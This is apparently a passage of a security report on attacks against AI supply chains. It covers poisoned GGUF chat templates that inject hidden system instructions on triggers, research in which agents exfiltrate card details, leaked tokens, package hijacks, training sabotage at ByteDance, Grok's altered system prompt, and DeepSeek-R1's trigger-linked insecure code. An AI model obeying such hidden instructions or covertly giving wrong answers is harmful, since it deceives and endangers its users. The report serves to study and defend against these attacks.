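The models were in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. A safetensors model usually comes with a pile of separate settings files, but GGUF puts everything in one file, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains. The file has four parts, in this order:

1. a header and a table of metadata, which includes the chat template
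2. a table showing where each tensor (a block of weights) begins and ends
3. some padding
4. the weights

Developers usually publish full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed GGUF versions that most people run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. People who run models at home are therefore used to downloading them from strangers.

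A language model only continues a piece of text, so it needs a template that puts markers around each message to show whether it came from the user, the model or the "system", meaning the operator, whose instructions normally take priority. The program that runs the model applies the template before every reply. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, which legitimate templates need for features such as letting the model use tools.

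### A harmless template with a trigger

The documentation for *c4nary*, a free tool that checks GGUF files, includes a harmless example of a poisoned chat template. The template formats the conversation as usual, then adds a system instruction to recommend a made-up company, acme-corp, if the latest message contains the word "deploy".

| The user types | The model reads |
|---|---|
| "How do I bake bread?" | The question in the usual format |
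| "How do I deploy my website?" | The question in the usual format, then a system instruction to always recommend acme-corp |

The chat window shows only the question and the reply, so the user never sees the added instruction.

Fogel and colleagues describe this kind of change with a formula. If T is the original template, T′ the altered one, m the conversation, τ the trigger and π the hidden instruction, then

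T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ
T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would with the original template, so ordinary tests of its answers cannot reveal the change. A learned backdoor is slightly easier to detect, because planting it changes the weights and may affect other answers a little.

### The Mir2k models

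*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün, who runs a security project called Malspark, carried out the scan on 26 November and published the results the next day. The scan found five malicious models, two from an account called Mir2k and three from one called timdedid. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", so they appealed to people already looking for altered models.

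Each Mir2k file had a Windows trojan after the last tensor. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that its tables point to, so they ignored the trojan and the model worked normally. This trick would fail with safetensors, whose loader rejects a file with extra data after the last tensor. In one model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that checked only the end of the file would miss it. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for.

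Hugging Face's virus scan may not have covered these files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from a German AI website, notes that the scan checks only files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models had nine billion parameters, which would take up 4.5 GB even at four bits each.

On 26 November Mir2k replaced the templates in both models. The new templates added a French system message instructing the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user ran that line, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

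Mir2k changed the templates twice that day, about nine hours apart. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the first version of the command looked in a fixed download folder. The second searched all the user's folders and took the largest GGUF file it found. This would have helped the command find models stored elsewhere, but it would presumably fail for anyone who already had a larger GGUF file.

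The trojan, called ollie, stole browser passwords and targeted cryptocurrency wallets. It could record keystrokes and the webcam, and it mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle. It also marked itself as critical to Windows, so ending the process crashed the computer. A researcher who only wanted to demonstrate an attack would not need most of these features. Mir2k's models are among the clearest cases of an attack on a model hub, although ThreatRoundup reports no link to any known criminal group.

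KIberblick and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, both say that Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November. ThreatRoundup says the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. The dates are consistent if one repository stayed empty until the 24th.

The more important error is in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃, 2026), an article from the Hong Kong news site HK01. It says that the early files were completely clean, but they already contained the trojan, and only their templates were clean.

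### The timdedid models

The three timdedid models were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, uploaded on 21 and 22 November and aimed at people interested in security. They contained no trojan. If the user's latest message included "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive addressed to an AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer. The directive was to download a script from a hacked website and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has publicly established what the script did.

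"What is" is a strange choice of trigger. An attacker normally wants a phrase that the intended victims will type but a tester probably won't, and almost anyone testing a new model will soon ask it what something is. The phrase makes the attack very likely to start, but it also gives a careful user many chances to notice something odd. In a chat program without access to PowerShell, the model could only have written about the instruction or ignored it.

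Even when someone used the model to run an agent, the attack could work only if the model followed the template's instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Nobody has published a test of how often the timdedid models followed the instruction. A model this small is also a poor choice for running an agent, which probably reduced the number of potential victims.

### What 2,428 downloads can show

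By 27 November the five models had 2,428 downloads in total. The two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458, and the three timdedid models had 482 combined. Düzgün's headline calls the downloads "victims", although the article says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

The Mir2k downloads, about 80% of the total, are especially hard to interpret. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November received the trojan but not the template that instructed the model to print the command. The trojan would have stayed unused unless they downloaded the new version or ran it some other way. Düzgün counted the downloads only a day after the change, so many of them probably came before it. People who got the new template would run the trojan that way only if they used Windows and pasted an unexplained command into PowerShell.

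The number of affected users could be higher than 2,428, which Faisal calls an upper bound. The download counter reached 2,807 before the models were taken down, and a company might download a model once and copy it to many employees. The only safe conclusion is that the number of infected computers is unknown, as KIberblick says.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy. Faisal reported this on 28 November, so 黃's date of 29 November is probably a day late. KIberblick confirmed on the 29th that all five were disabled, but found a copy of a timdedid model still available from Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's report. Disabling the repositories also didn't protect people who already had the files.

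Most news reports only summarised the account of Düzgün, who was also releasing a GGUF scanner called gguf-radar. KIberblick's checks and Hugging Face's decision to disable the models independently confirm that the files existed and that the company considered them harmful, but not how the trojan worked.

### Pillar Security's warning in 2025

The company Pillar Security had described the template half of this attack 16 months earlier. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) reported a demonstration with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The altered template made the model add a malicious script when a user asked for a web page, but had no effect when the user asked for a joke.

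Fogel also found a way to hide a poisoned template from people who checked for one. A repository often contains several GGUF files, compressed to different degrees, and Hugging Face's website displayed only the first file's template. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the others. Neither Mir2k nor timdedid is reported to have used this trick.

Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later Hugging Face replied that this was an issue with how its website displayed templates, not a vulnerability, but that it would consider the point in future versions. LM Studio replied that users were responsible for choosing trusted models. Both answers are understandable, since a template that adds instructions is working as designed. But they left users to check templates themselves, and Hugging Face's page could show them the wrong one.

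An earlier flaw involving templates was easier to fix. In 2024 a researcher found that a malicious template could run commands on the computer, because a popular Python library ran Jinja2 without restrictions. Running templates in a restricted environment prevents this, but a template can still add a sentence to the conversation, which is all that Mir2k and timdedid needed.

### Tests on 18 models

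A demonstration on one model had not shown whether others would follow hidden instructions as readily. Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar and the technology company Fujitsu, tested 18 models from seven families, with one billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with both the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger.

In the main experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. In another experiment, the trigger was "include references if relevant" and the instruction was to add the attacker's link.

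| Hidden instruction | What the researchers measured | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give subtly wrong answers | Correct answers | 90% | 15% |
| Add a visible link | Answers containing the link | 0% | 90% |
| Hide the link in a comment that readers don't see | Answers containing the link | 0% | 81% |
| Add the link in encoded form | Answers containing the link | 0% | 67% |

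The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest." The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models using four programs for running language models, and the results differed by less than five percentage points on average.

*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) also reports that models with high scores for following instructions were more vulnerable. This makes sense because the attack relies on the model following instructions rather than making a mistake. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models in the test, answered only 0.2% of questions correctly after the trigger.

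These are good measurements of how often a model obeys once the trigger is present, but they don't measure how often the trigger would appear in practice, because the researchers added it to the questions.

Results were more mixed for agents. In a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task 61% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 69%, but Qwen3-8B only 19%. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or ran out of space while still reasoning. The timdedid models were much smaller members of the same Qwen3 family, so their hidden instruction may well have failed often, though it was a different instruction in a different setting.

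A larger Qwen3 model was easier to hijack. Fogel and colleagues ran a web-browsing agent on a poisoned 14-billion-parameter version and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on a checkout page without the user typing them. In all four trials, the agent sent the card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase as normal. Four trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but they show that the trigger need not come from the user.

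The poisoned files passed all of Hugging Face's automatic scans. Defences that clean or label the text an agent reads did little, because the template adds its instruction separately. Warning the model to ignore injected instructions reduced Mistral-8B's rate on another set of tasks from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate work. Requiring a person to approve every command would be a more promising defence against orders like the timdedid one, because the command has to leave the model before it can do harm.

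*BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study from the same month, also planted backdoors by changing only the template. It proposes using another language model to detect malicious templates. Changing the template can also protect a model. Fogel reports that a template designed to resist manipulation, combined with a safety-focused system prompt, improved refusals of harmful requests by an average of 12.5% across seven models.

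### The Splunk and Canary audits

Before November 2026, two audits had looked for poisoned templates on Hugging Face. One, described in *Trust at Inference Time* by James Hodgkinson of the data-analysis company Splunk, used data from January 2026. Hodgkinson downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which was enough to read the template. He reduced about 156,000 GGUF files to roughly 50 distinct templates and found nothing malicious. He called template poisoning a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

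Splunk's figure of 50 templates is suspiciously low. Fogel put the number of distinct templates at around 2,600 in the same month, and Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 in April. Splunk had removed duplicates and what Hodgkinson calls structural noise, so the totals probably reflect different ways of counting. But a backdoor can take up fewer than ten lines in a template of several hundred, so grouping similar templates might discard a poisoned one. Splunk's result is reasonable evidence that poisoning was not common in January, but weaker evidence that it was absent.

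The other audit comes from the anonymous makers of c4nary. Their earlier web page, *Canary*, reports 24 "malicious templates" and no false positives among more than 130,000 templates. Twenty tried to run code on the computer, using the older flaw, and four changed the model's behaviour. The later c4nary documentation covers 137,698 templates and reports 28 flagged repositories, 24 with code and four that changed behaviour. Both accounts give the number 24, but in the later one it counts only the repositories with code.

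The later account no longer presents the templates as attacks and describes all 28 as consistent with tests, research or demonstrations. The clearest behavioural example contained instructions to insert a link and not mention the instructions, but its uploader had named it "test-qwen2.5-7B". The claim of no false positives means only that the tool's makers reviewed their own findings and found the dangerous construction in every flagged template. It doesn't establish that anyone intended harm or that the tool missed nothing.

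An anonymous audit deserves some caution, but this one is easier to check than most because the tool is public and names at least one of the models. The audit's main weakness is that it examined only one representative file per repository, so it could have missed an attacker who used Fogel's trick of putting the clean template in the first file.

Neither audit contradicts Düzgün's finding, since the malicious models appeared only in late November. Even on 25 November, a check of the templates alone would have found nothing wrong with the Mir2k models. Düzgün also looked for extra bytes after the weights, which Splunk could not have found with its partial downloads.

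### How close this comes to a learned backdoor

The timdedid models fit the definition of a backdoor quite well. The trigger was "What is", and the hidden behaviour was an attempt to run the attacker's script. A rarer trigger would fit the definition better, because a phrase this common activates the backdoor much of the time.

The Mir2k models fit it less well. After Mir2k changed the template, the model was supposed to print the command in every reply, whatever the user typed, and the attack could work only if the user saw the command. Mir2k made the change by publishing a new version of the file, though the delay between the upload and the attack can make the change look like a trigger.

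Both campaigns are still closer to poisoning than the pickle malware was. The model had to follow the hidden instructions, so these attacks needed working weights, whereas the fake Qwen2 model did not. This report counts them as poisoning, even though the models had learned nothing new.

The behaviour is also much easier to remove because it comes from the template and not the weights. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the program a previously reviewed template in place of the one in the file. That would have disabled the hidden instructions in all five models without changing any weights, though the Mir2k trojan would still have been at the end of the file.

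## Stolen accounts and hijacked releases

Downloading only from trusted publishers doesn't protect people from an attacker with write access, who can change a publisher's files under its real name. It would have protected them from PoisonGPT, which used a near-copy of a trusted name, and from most of the malicious uploads on Hugging Face. Security researchers have shown that outsiders could get write access to well-known models, and intruders have hijacked at least three widely used machine-learning packages.

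### Leaked Hugging Face tokens

A program that uploads files to Hugging Face identifies itself with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. Developers sometimes publish code that contains their tokens. In November 2023 the security company Lasso searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for strings in the token format, then checked with Hugging Face which ones still worked. Lanyado (2023) reports in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that 1,681 tokens were valid and gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations.

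Of these tokens, 655 gave write access, 77 of them to an organisation's files and the rest presumably only to their owners' personal models. The 77 let Lasso modify the files of Meta's Llama 2, BigScience (which makes Bloom) and EleutherAI. With such access, Mithril could have published its model under EleutherAI's real name instead of a misspelled one.

Lasso proved its access by creating a model repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account. It could also change 14 datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. An attacker with the same access could have poisoned the training data of everyone who used them, without having to buy an expired domain or time a Wikipedia edit.

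Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Lanyado doesn't say whether anyone had used the tokens before then, though anyone could have run the same searches. GitHub already revoked its own tokens automatically when they appeared in public code, and Lanyado urged Hugging Face to do something similar.

### Abandoned account names

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. If a company deletes its account, anyone can register the account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Unit 42 calls this model namespace reuse. The attacker needs only upload access, but the effect is much the same as with write access, because programs that still use the old name download the attacker's model.

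If a company deletes its account, users' programs stop working until somebody takes the name, which gives users some warning. If the company first moved its models to a new account, perhaps after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the programs fetch the attacker's model without interruption, so users get no warning.

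Unit 42 found that the model catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, included models whose names could be registered again. It registered one name from each catalogue and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When the services ran the models, Unit 42 gained control of the machines, although Google's was an isolated container with limited access to other systems. Kaggle also offered models with reusable names, and thousands of open-source projects referred to such models.

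Google responded to the report in February 2025 by scanning daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocking their deployment. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* confirms that Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes no fix from either. Unit 42 says the risk still exists.

Developers can protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model. This works much like checking a hash. An attacker who recreates the name can't recreate the pinned version, so the request fails.

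According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an attacker could also use the flaw in Hugging Face's safetensors conversion service, mentioned earlier, to pose as the service's bot and propose changes to any model whose owner trusted the bot.

### The PyTorch nightly build

In 2022, the Linux version of PyTorch's experimental "nightly" release needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software. Python's installer gave PyPI priority, so people who used it to install the Linux nightly version between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

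The malware ran only if a program loaded the package, which PyTorch says doesn't happen by default. It then sent an outside server the keys used to log in to other machines, up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, so it couldn't have stolen a large model's weights, and nothing in PyTorch's analysis suggests that it changed any.

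According to Wiz (2022), a cloud-security company, the uploader later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. Researchers do test whether installers can be fooled this way, but collecting a computer's name would have been enough to show that it worked. Copying strangers' login keys is hard to justify as a demonstration, so the case is better classed as an attack, though there is some doubt about the motive.

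PyTorch renamed the package and registered a placeholder on PyPI. As with abandoned account names, the uploader had claimed a name that other people's software already relied on, without breaking into anything.

### Ultralytics

In December 2024, an attacker hijacked the Python package of Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO family of models for finding objects in pictures. The package had 61 million downloads at the time. The attacker first exploited a weakness in the automated process that builds each release on GitHub, which let two malicious versions out through the project's normal release system. The developers replaced them with clean versions, but the attacker then uploaded two more malicious versions directly to PyPI.

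PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how investigators told the two methods apart. The project's release system gave each package a signed record of how it was made. The first two malicious versions had this record, so the malicious code must have entered through either the source code or the build. The last two had no record and no matching activity in the source code. PyPI concluded that the attacker had used an old, unrevoked publishing token, possibly left over from before the project adopted short-lived credentials.

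The malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours in total, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024). Three of the four installed a program that used the victim's computer to mine Monero. The other copied environment variables and a list of files to a free web service that kept only the first 100 messages at each address. The address for Linux computers filled up in 43 seconds. Of the 50 Linux runs recorded, 44 were on GitHub's automated build machines. The attacker probably learned little from most victims, and the number of messages is a poor measure of how many people the attack affected.

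Hugging Face's scanners had flagged several Ultralytics models, which led to reports that the attacker had tampered with them. Schulz and colleagues examined the warnings and judged them false alarms. The scanners had reacted to a common Python function that the models used legitimately. The researchers found malicious changes only in the package's Python code.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. A malicious version of Trivy had already entered that process through third-party software. LiteLLM also kept its long-lived publishing credentials there, and the attackers stole them and used them to publish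 under LiteLLM's name.

Sources differ on how long the hijacked LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because it runs the registry. The security company Integrity360 also puts the discovery at 11:48, more than an hour after the first upload at 10:39.

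PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads in those 152 minutes. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times over the same period, so nearly half of installations took the newest version automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies.

The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and login keys. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, posted a partial list of its targets that also includes folders for Bitcoin, Ethereum and Monero wallets. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), from the company that first reported the attack, adds that the malware could spread through Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. After the warning appeared on GitHub, the attackers closed it using a maintainer's account with write access and flooded the discussion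 with bots.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) connects the LiteLLM attack to a campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March and also reached tools from the security company Checkmarx and JavaScript packages. On 27 March the attackers published malicious versions of Telnyx, a communications package, and these versions stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals developers' credentials and attackers use them to hijack the next package.

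### Why the intruders left the models alone

None of these intruders is known to have altered a model, although the hijacked packages gave them several ways to change how models behaved.

| Package | What the intruder did | What a poisoner could have done |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Copied login keys and small files | Changed the calculations of models that used the package |
| Ultralytics | Mined Monero and copied environment variables | Changed the objects that YOLO reported, or replaced its weights |
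| LiteLLM | Stole passwords and keys | Added hidden instructions to requests, or rewritten the answers |

The Ultralytics attacker came especially close to backdooring a model. One of the altered files defined the YOLO model, and the cryptocurrency miner started when a program created that model. A few lines of different code there could have made YOLO ignore a chosen object.

Money is the simplest explanation for the attackers' choices. As with the malware in model files, stolen keys and miners make money sooner than altered weights would. The developer of ComfyUI, an image-generation program whose add-ons include some that use Ultralytics, noticed that the first miner ran on Linux and Mac but not Windows, and thought it was probably aimed at servers. That fits an attacker who wanted computing power and didn't care which models the servers ran.

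But three cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and all three involve software packages, where ordinary malware is the obvious choice. LiteLLM's attackers had also just hit targets unrelated to AI. Someone who wanted to poison a model would have more reason to steal a token like those Lasso found, which could let them change the weights directly. The package hijacks are good evidence of what thieves do with write access, but much weaker evidence of what a government or business rival would do with it.

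OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). The company made a stronger claim about its published packages and container images, saying it had verified that they were clean (Mitchell, 2026, *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*).

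### Whether anyone would notice altered weights

Intruders may be altering weights without anyone noticing. The known attacks had obvious symptoms. Snyk, a software-security company, reports that the miner got some Ultralytics users banned from Google's Colab service for suspected abuse, and that others saw unusually high processor use. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack after a bug in the malware made it launch copies of itself until a computer crashed. Changing some numbers in a weights file would cause none of these symptoms, so poisoning could be as common as mining and theft and still be missing from the public record.

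This explanation is weaker for a model that has been public for some time. Hugging Face stores models in repositories that record each change, and an altered file has a different hash. After its compromise, LiteLLM checked earlier releases from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 against its source code and found that they matched. A model's publisher can similarly compare the public weights with a private copy. In comments to Infosecurity Magazine, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig recommends backing up weights as rigorously as databases. Without such a copy, a publisher could still look for changes that nobody on the team remembers making.

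A new model is harder to check because its weights are supposed to differ from the previous version's, and there is no readable source code to compare them with. If an intruder altered the weights before the publisher made a backup, as the first Ultralytics attack altered the software before release, the backup would contain the change too. The publisher would have to find the change by testing the model's behaviour or searching for hidden triggers.

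Delaying installation also works much better against malware than against altered weights. PyPI recommends that developers set their installers to ignore any version less than about three days old, except for urgent security fixes. That rule would have blocked all the malicious versions of Ultralytics, LiteLLM and Telnyx, because somebody found each of them within hours. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem during those three days, and a model with one altered fact or a rare trigger could easily go unnoticed for much longer.

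Hugging Face could use its own records to check for undetected tampering. It could list every change to a popular model's weights made with a token that later turned up in public, then ask the model's owners whether they had made it. It could start with the 77 tokens that gave Lasso access to organisations. If the owners recognised all the changes, undetected tampering through those tokens would be unlikely. If they didn't recognise a change, investigators could compare the model's files from before and after it.

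## Insiders and model makers: ByteDance, xAI and DeepSeek

People who work where a model is trained may be able to edit its training code or data without stealing a token or hijacking a package, and the company's managers decide what the model should learn. ByteDance in 2024 and xAI in 2025 each reported that someone had misused inside access. Also in 2025, a security company found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet. Only the ByteDance case involved interference with training, and nothing suggests that the person responsible was trying to plant a backdoor.

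### What ByteDance confirmed

On 19 October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern worked in the company's advertising technology team. The company said that its businesses were unaffected and that it had informed the intern's school and industry partners.

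Posts on Chinese social media had claimed much more. Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* describes a rumour that the intern had used malware from Hugging Face to add broken code to a model, causing losses of tens of millions of dollars. Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project* reports that other posts claimed he had disrupted 8,000 graphics processors, which ByteDance called inaccurate. A recording about uploading malicious code also circulated, but a GitHub page described it as fake the same day, according to it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars*. The headline of Rogelberg's (2024) article, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, nevertheless stated $10 million in damage as fact.

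ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The suit alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The claim was about a ninth of the $10 million in the headline. ByteDance had little reason to ask for less than it had lost, although it may have doubted that an intern could pay more.

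The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. Bloomberg journalists saw the ruling, and iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays their report. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

### Ten days or five months

Tian gave his account in a podcast released on 12 October 2026. He said that another intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and that he had done the same in response, using a program that GPT had helped him write. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (Yang, 2026) quotes him denying that this was poisoning, but he apologised to ByteDance and said he accepted the damages.

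The same afternoon, former colleagues published a long technical report that contradicts him.

| Account | Period | What Tian did |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's lawsuit | June and July 2024 | Tampered with code in a research project |
| Tian | About ten days | Stopped or froze another intern's programs about five times |
| Former colleagues | March to 30 July 2024 | Repeatedly altered low-level code in several projects |

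The colleagues say they found a set of attack scripts in Tian's personal directory. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) lists them, and one was a reversed optimiser. An optimiser is the part of a training program that adjusts the weights. In its simplest form it changes each weight w like this:

w′ = w − ηg

Here g is the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if w increased, and η sets the size of the step. A reversed optimiser would add ηg instead, which makes the error larger. If the error is w², w is 1 and η is 0.1, then g is 2. A normal step reduces w to 0.8 and the error to 0.64, but a reversed step raises them to 1.2 and 1.44. An attacker could also reverse only some of the steps. If the steps are small and a share p of them are reversed, training makes about 1 − 2p of its normal progress. Reversing one step in ten would therefore cut progress by about a fifth, which the team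 might easily blame on a badly chosen setting.

Another script reportedly caused occasional deadlocks. Processors that train a model together regularly exchange results and wait for one another, so if one stops responding, they all stop. Rare, random stalls of this kind look like faulty hardware. Other scripts allegedly disguised the size of the gradients and altered timestamps to hide the changes from an audit.

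If the scripts are genuine and Tian used them, his account is badly incomplete. iFeng checked the GitHub profiles of three people who signed the colleagues' document (*被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). All three had been interns at ByteDance, and two were joint first authors on Goku, a video-generation project that the document says Tian disrupted. They were well placed to know what happened, but their own work suffered, and their identities don't prove who wrote the scripts. Huxiu warns that the document gives only one side and that Tian had not yet answered it. ByteDance's own dates fall between the two accounts.

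The motive is disputed too. Tian told Bloomberg that he wanted to free computing resources for other researchers. Huxiu objects that LlamaGen, the first project affected, used fewer than 100 processors at a time when nobody was monopolising them. It adds that spoiling a training run wastes computing power. Even the acts Tian admits don't entirely fit his explanation, because a frozen program usually keeps its processors occupied.

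### Sabotage without a trigger

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The ByteDance case was sabotage by this definition, because none of the alleged scripts would have taught a model to respond to a secret phrase or to favour Tian.

Whether it was also poisoning depends on which account is right. Stopping a program only delays a model, but reversing its optimiser changes what it learns. That would be a crude form of poisoning, similar to the attacks without triggers that reduce a classifier's accuracy. Tian became known in China as "the ByteDance poisoning intern", although whether any poisoning took place is still in dispute.

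The colleagues say it took more than four months to catch the person responsible, even though their experiments were visibly failing. An insider who planted a backdoor by adding a few hundred poisoned examples could be harder to catch, because the examples might cause no failures and so give nobody a reason to investigate.

### Grok and South Africa

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, someone changed the behaviour of the chatbot Grok without altering its training. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them before moving on to attacks on white farmers.

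xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes its full statement, which said that the change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation. The model reads it along with each user's message, so a single edit can affect everyone's answers immediately, and restoring the old text undoes the change. The weights stay the same throughout.

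Like the xAI edit, the poisoned chat templates on Hugging Face added hidden instructions, but they affected only people who had downloaded those models. The xAI edit applied to every reply Grok wrote on X and had no effective trigger, which is why users noticed it within hours. If Grok had followed the instruction only when someone asked about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen the result, and they might have taken it for Grok's normal answer.

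xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process, but named nobody and gave no motive. VentureBeat considers a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment all possible. It also quotes a reply in which Grok blamed a "rogue employee". That is not independent evidence, because a chatbot has no record of who edits its prompt.

The company announced three controls:

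1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could review each change.
2. It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.
3. A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

The second measure was overdue, since xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The published prompts soon proved unreliable. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, which xAI blamed on a code update made on 7 July (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025)). In its explanation, xAI quoted an instruction to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", but Willison found that this text had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI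 was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended automating the updates.

xAI was still more open than some of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by an American non-profit, found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their most advanced models. But a published prompt helps only if it is the one in use, and users can't check that. Banerjee and Aarne recommend attestation, a technical proof of which model and system prompt a user is getting. They also point out that someone who changed a system prompt could insert the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights.

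### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and made the weights public. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts contained politically sensitive words. This raised the possibility that DeepSeek had put a backdoor in its own model.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on the raw model, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of a system prompt. Some versions included who the code was for, such as a financial institution, and some added a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs, though none of these details were relevant to the tasks. The researchers ran each combination five times, producing 30,250 answers, and had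 another language model rate each answer's security from 1 to 5.

Without any added description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. For a Western open model, the rate was 16%, according to Lawfare. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose by 8.2 percentage points to 27.2%. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

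Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would predict. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and each answer counts as independent, the gap measured in standard errors is

z = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 2.2

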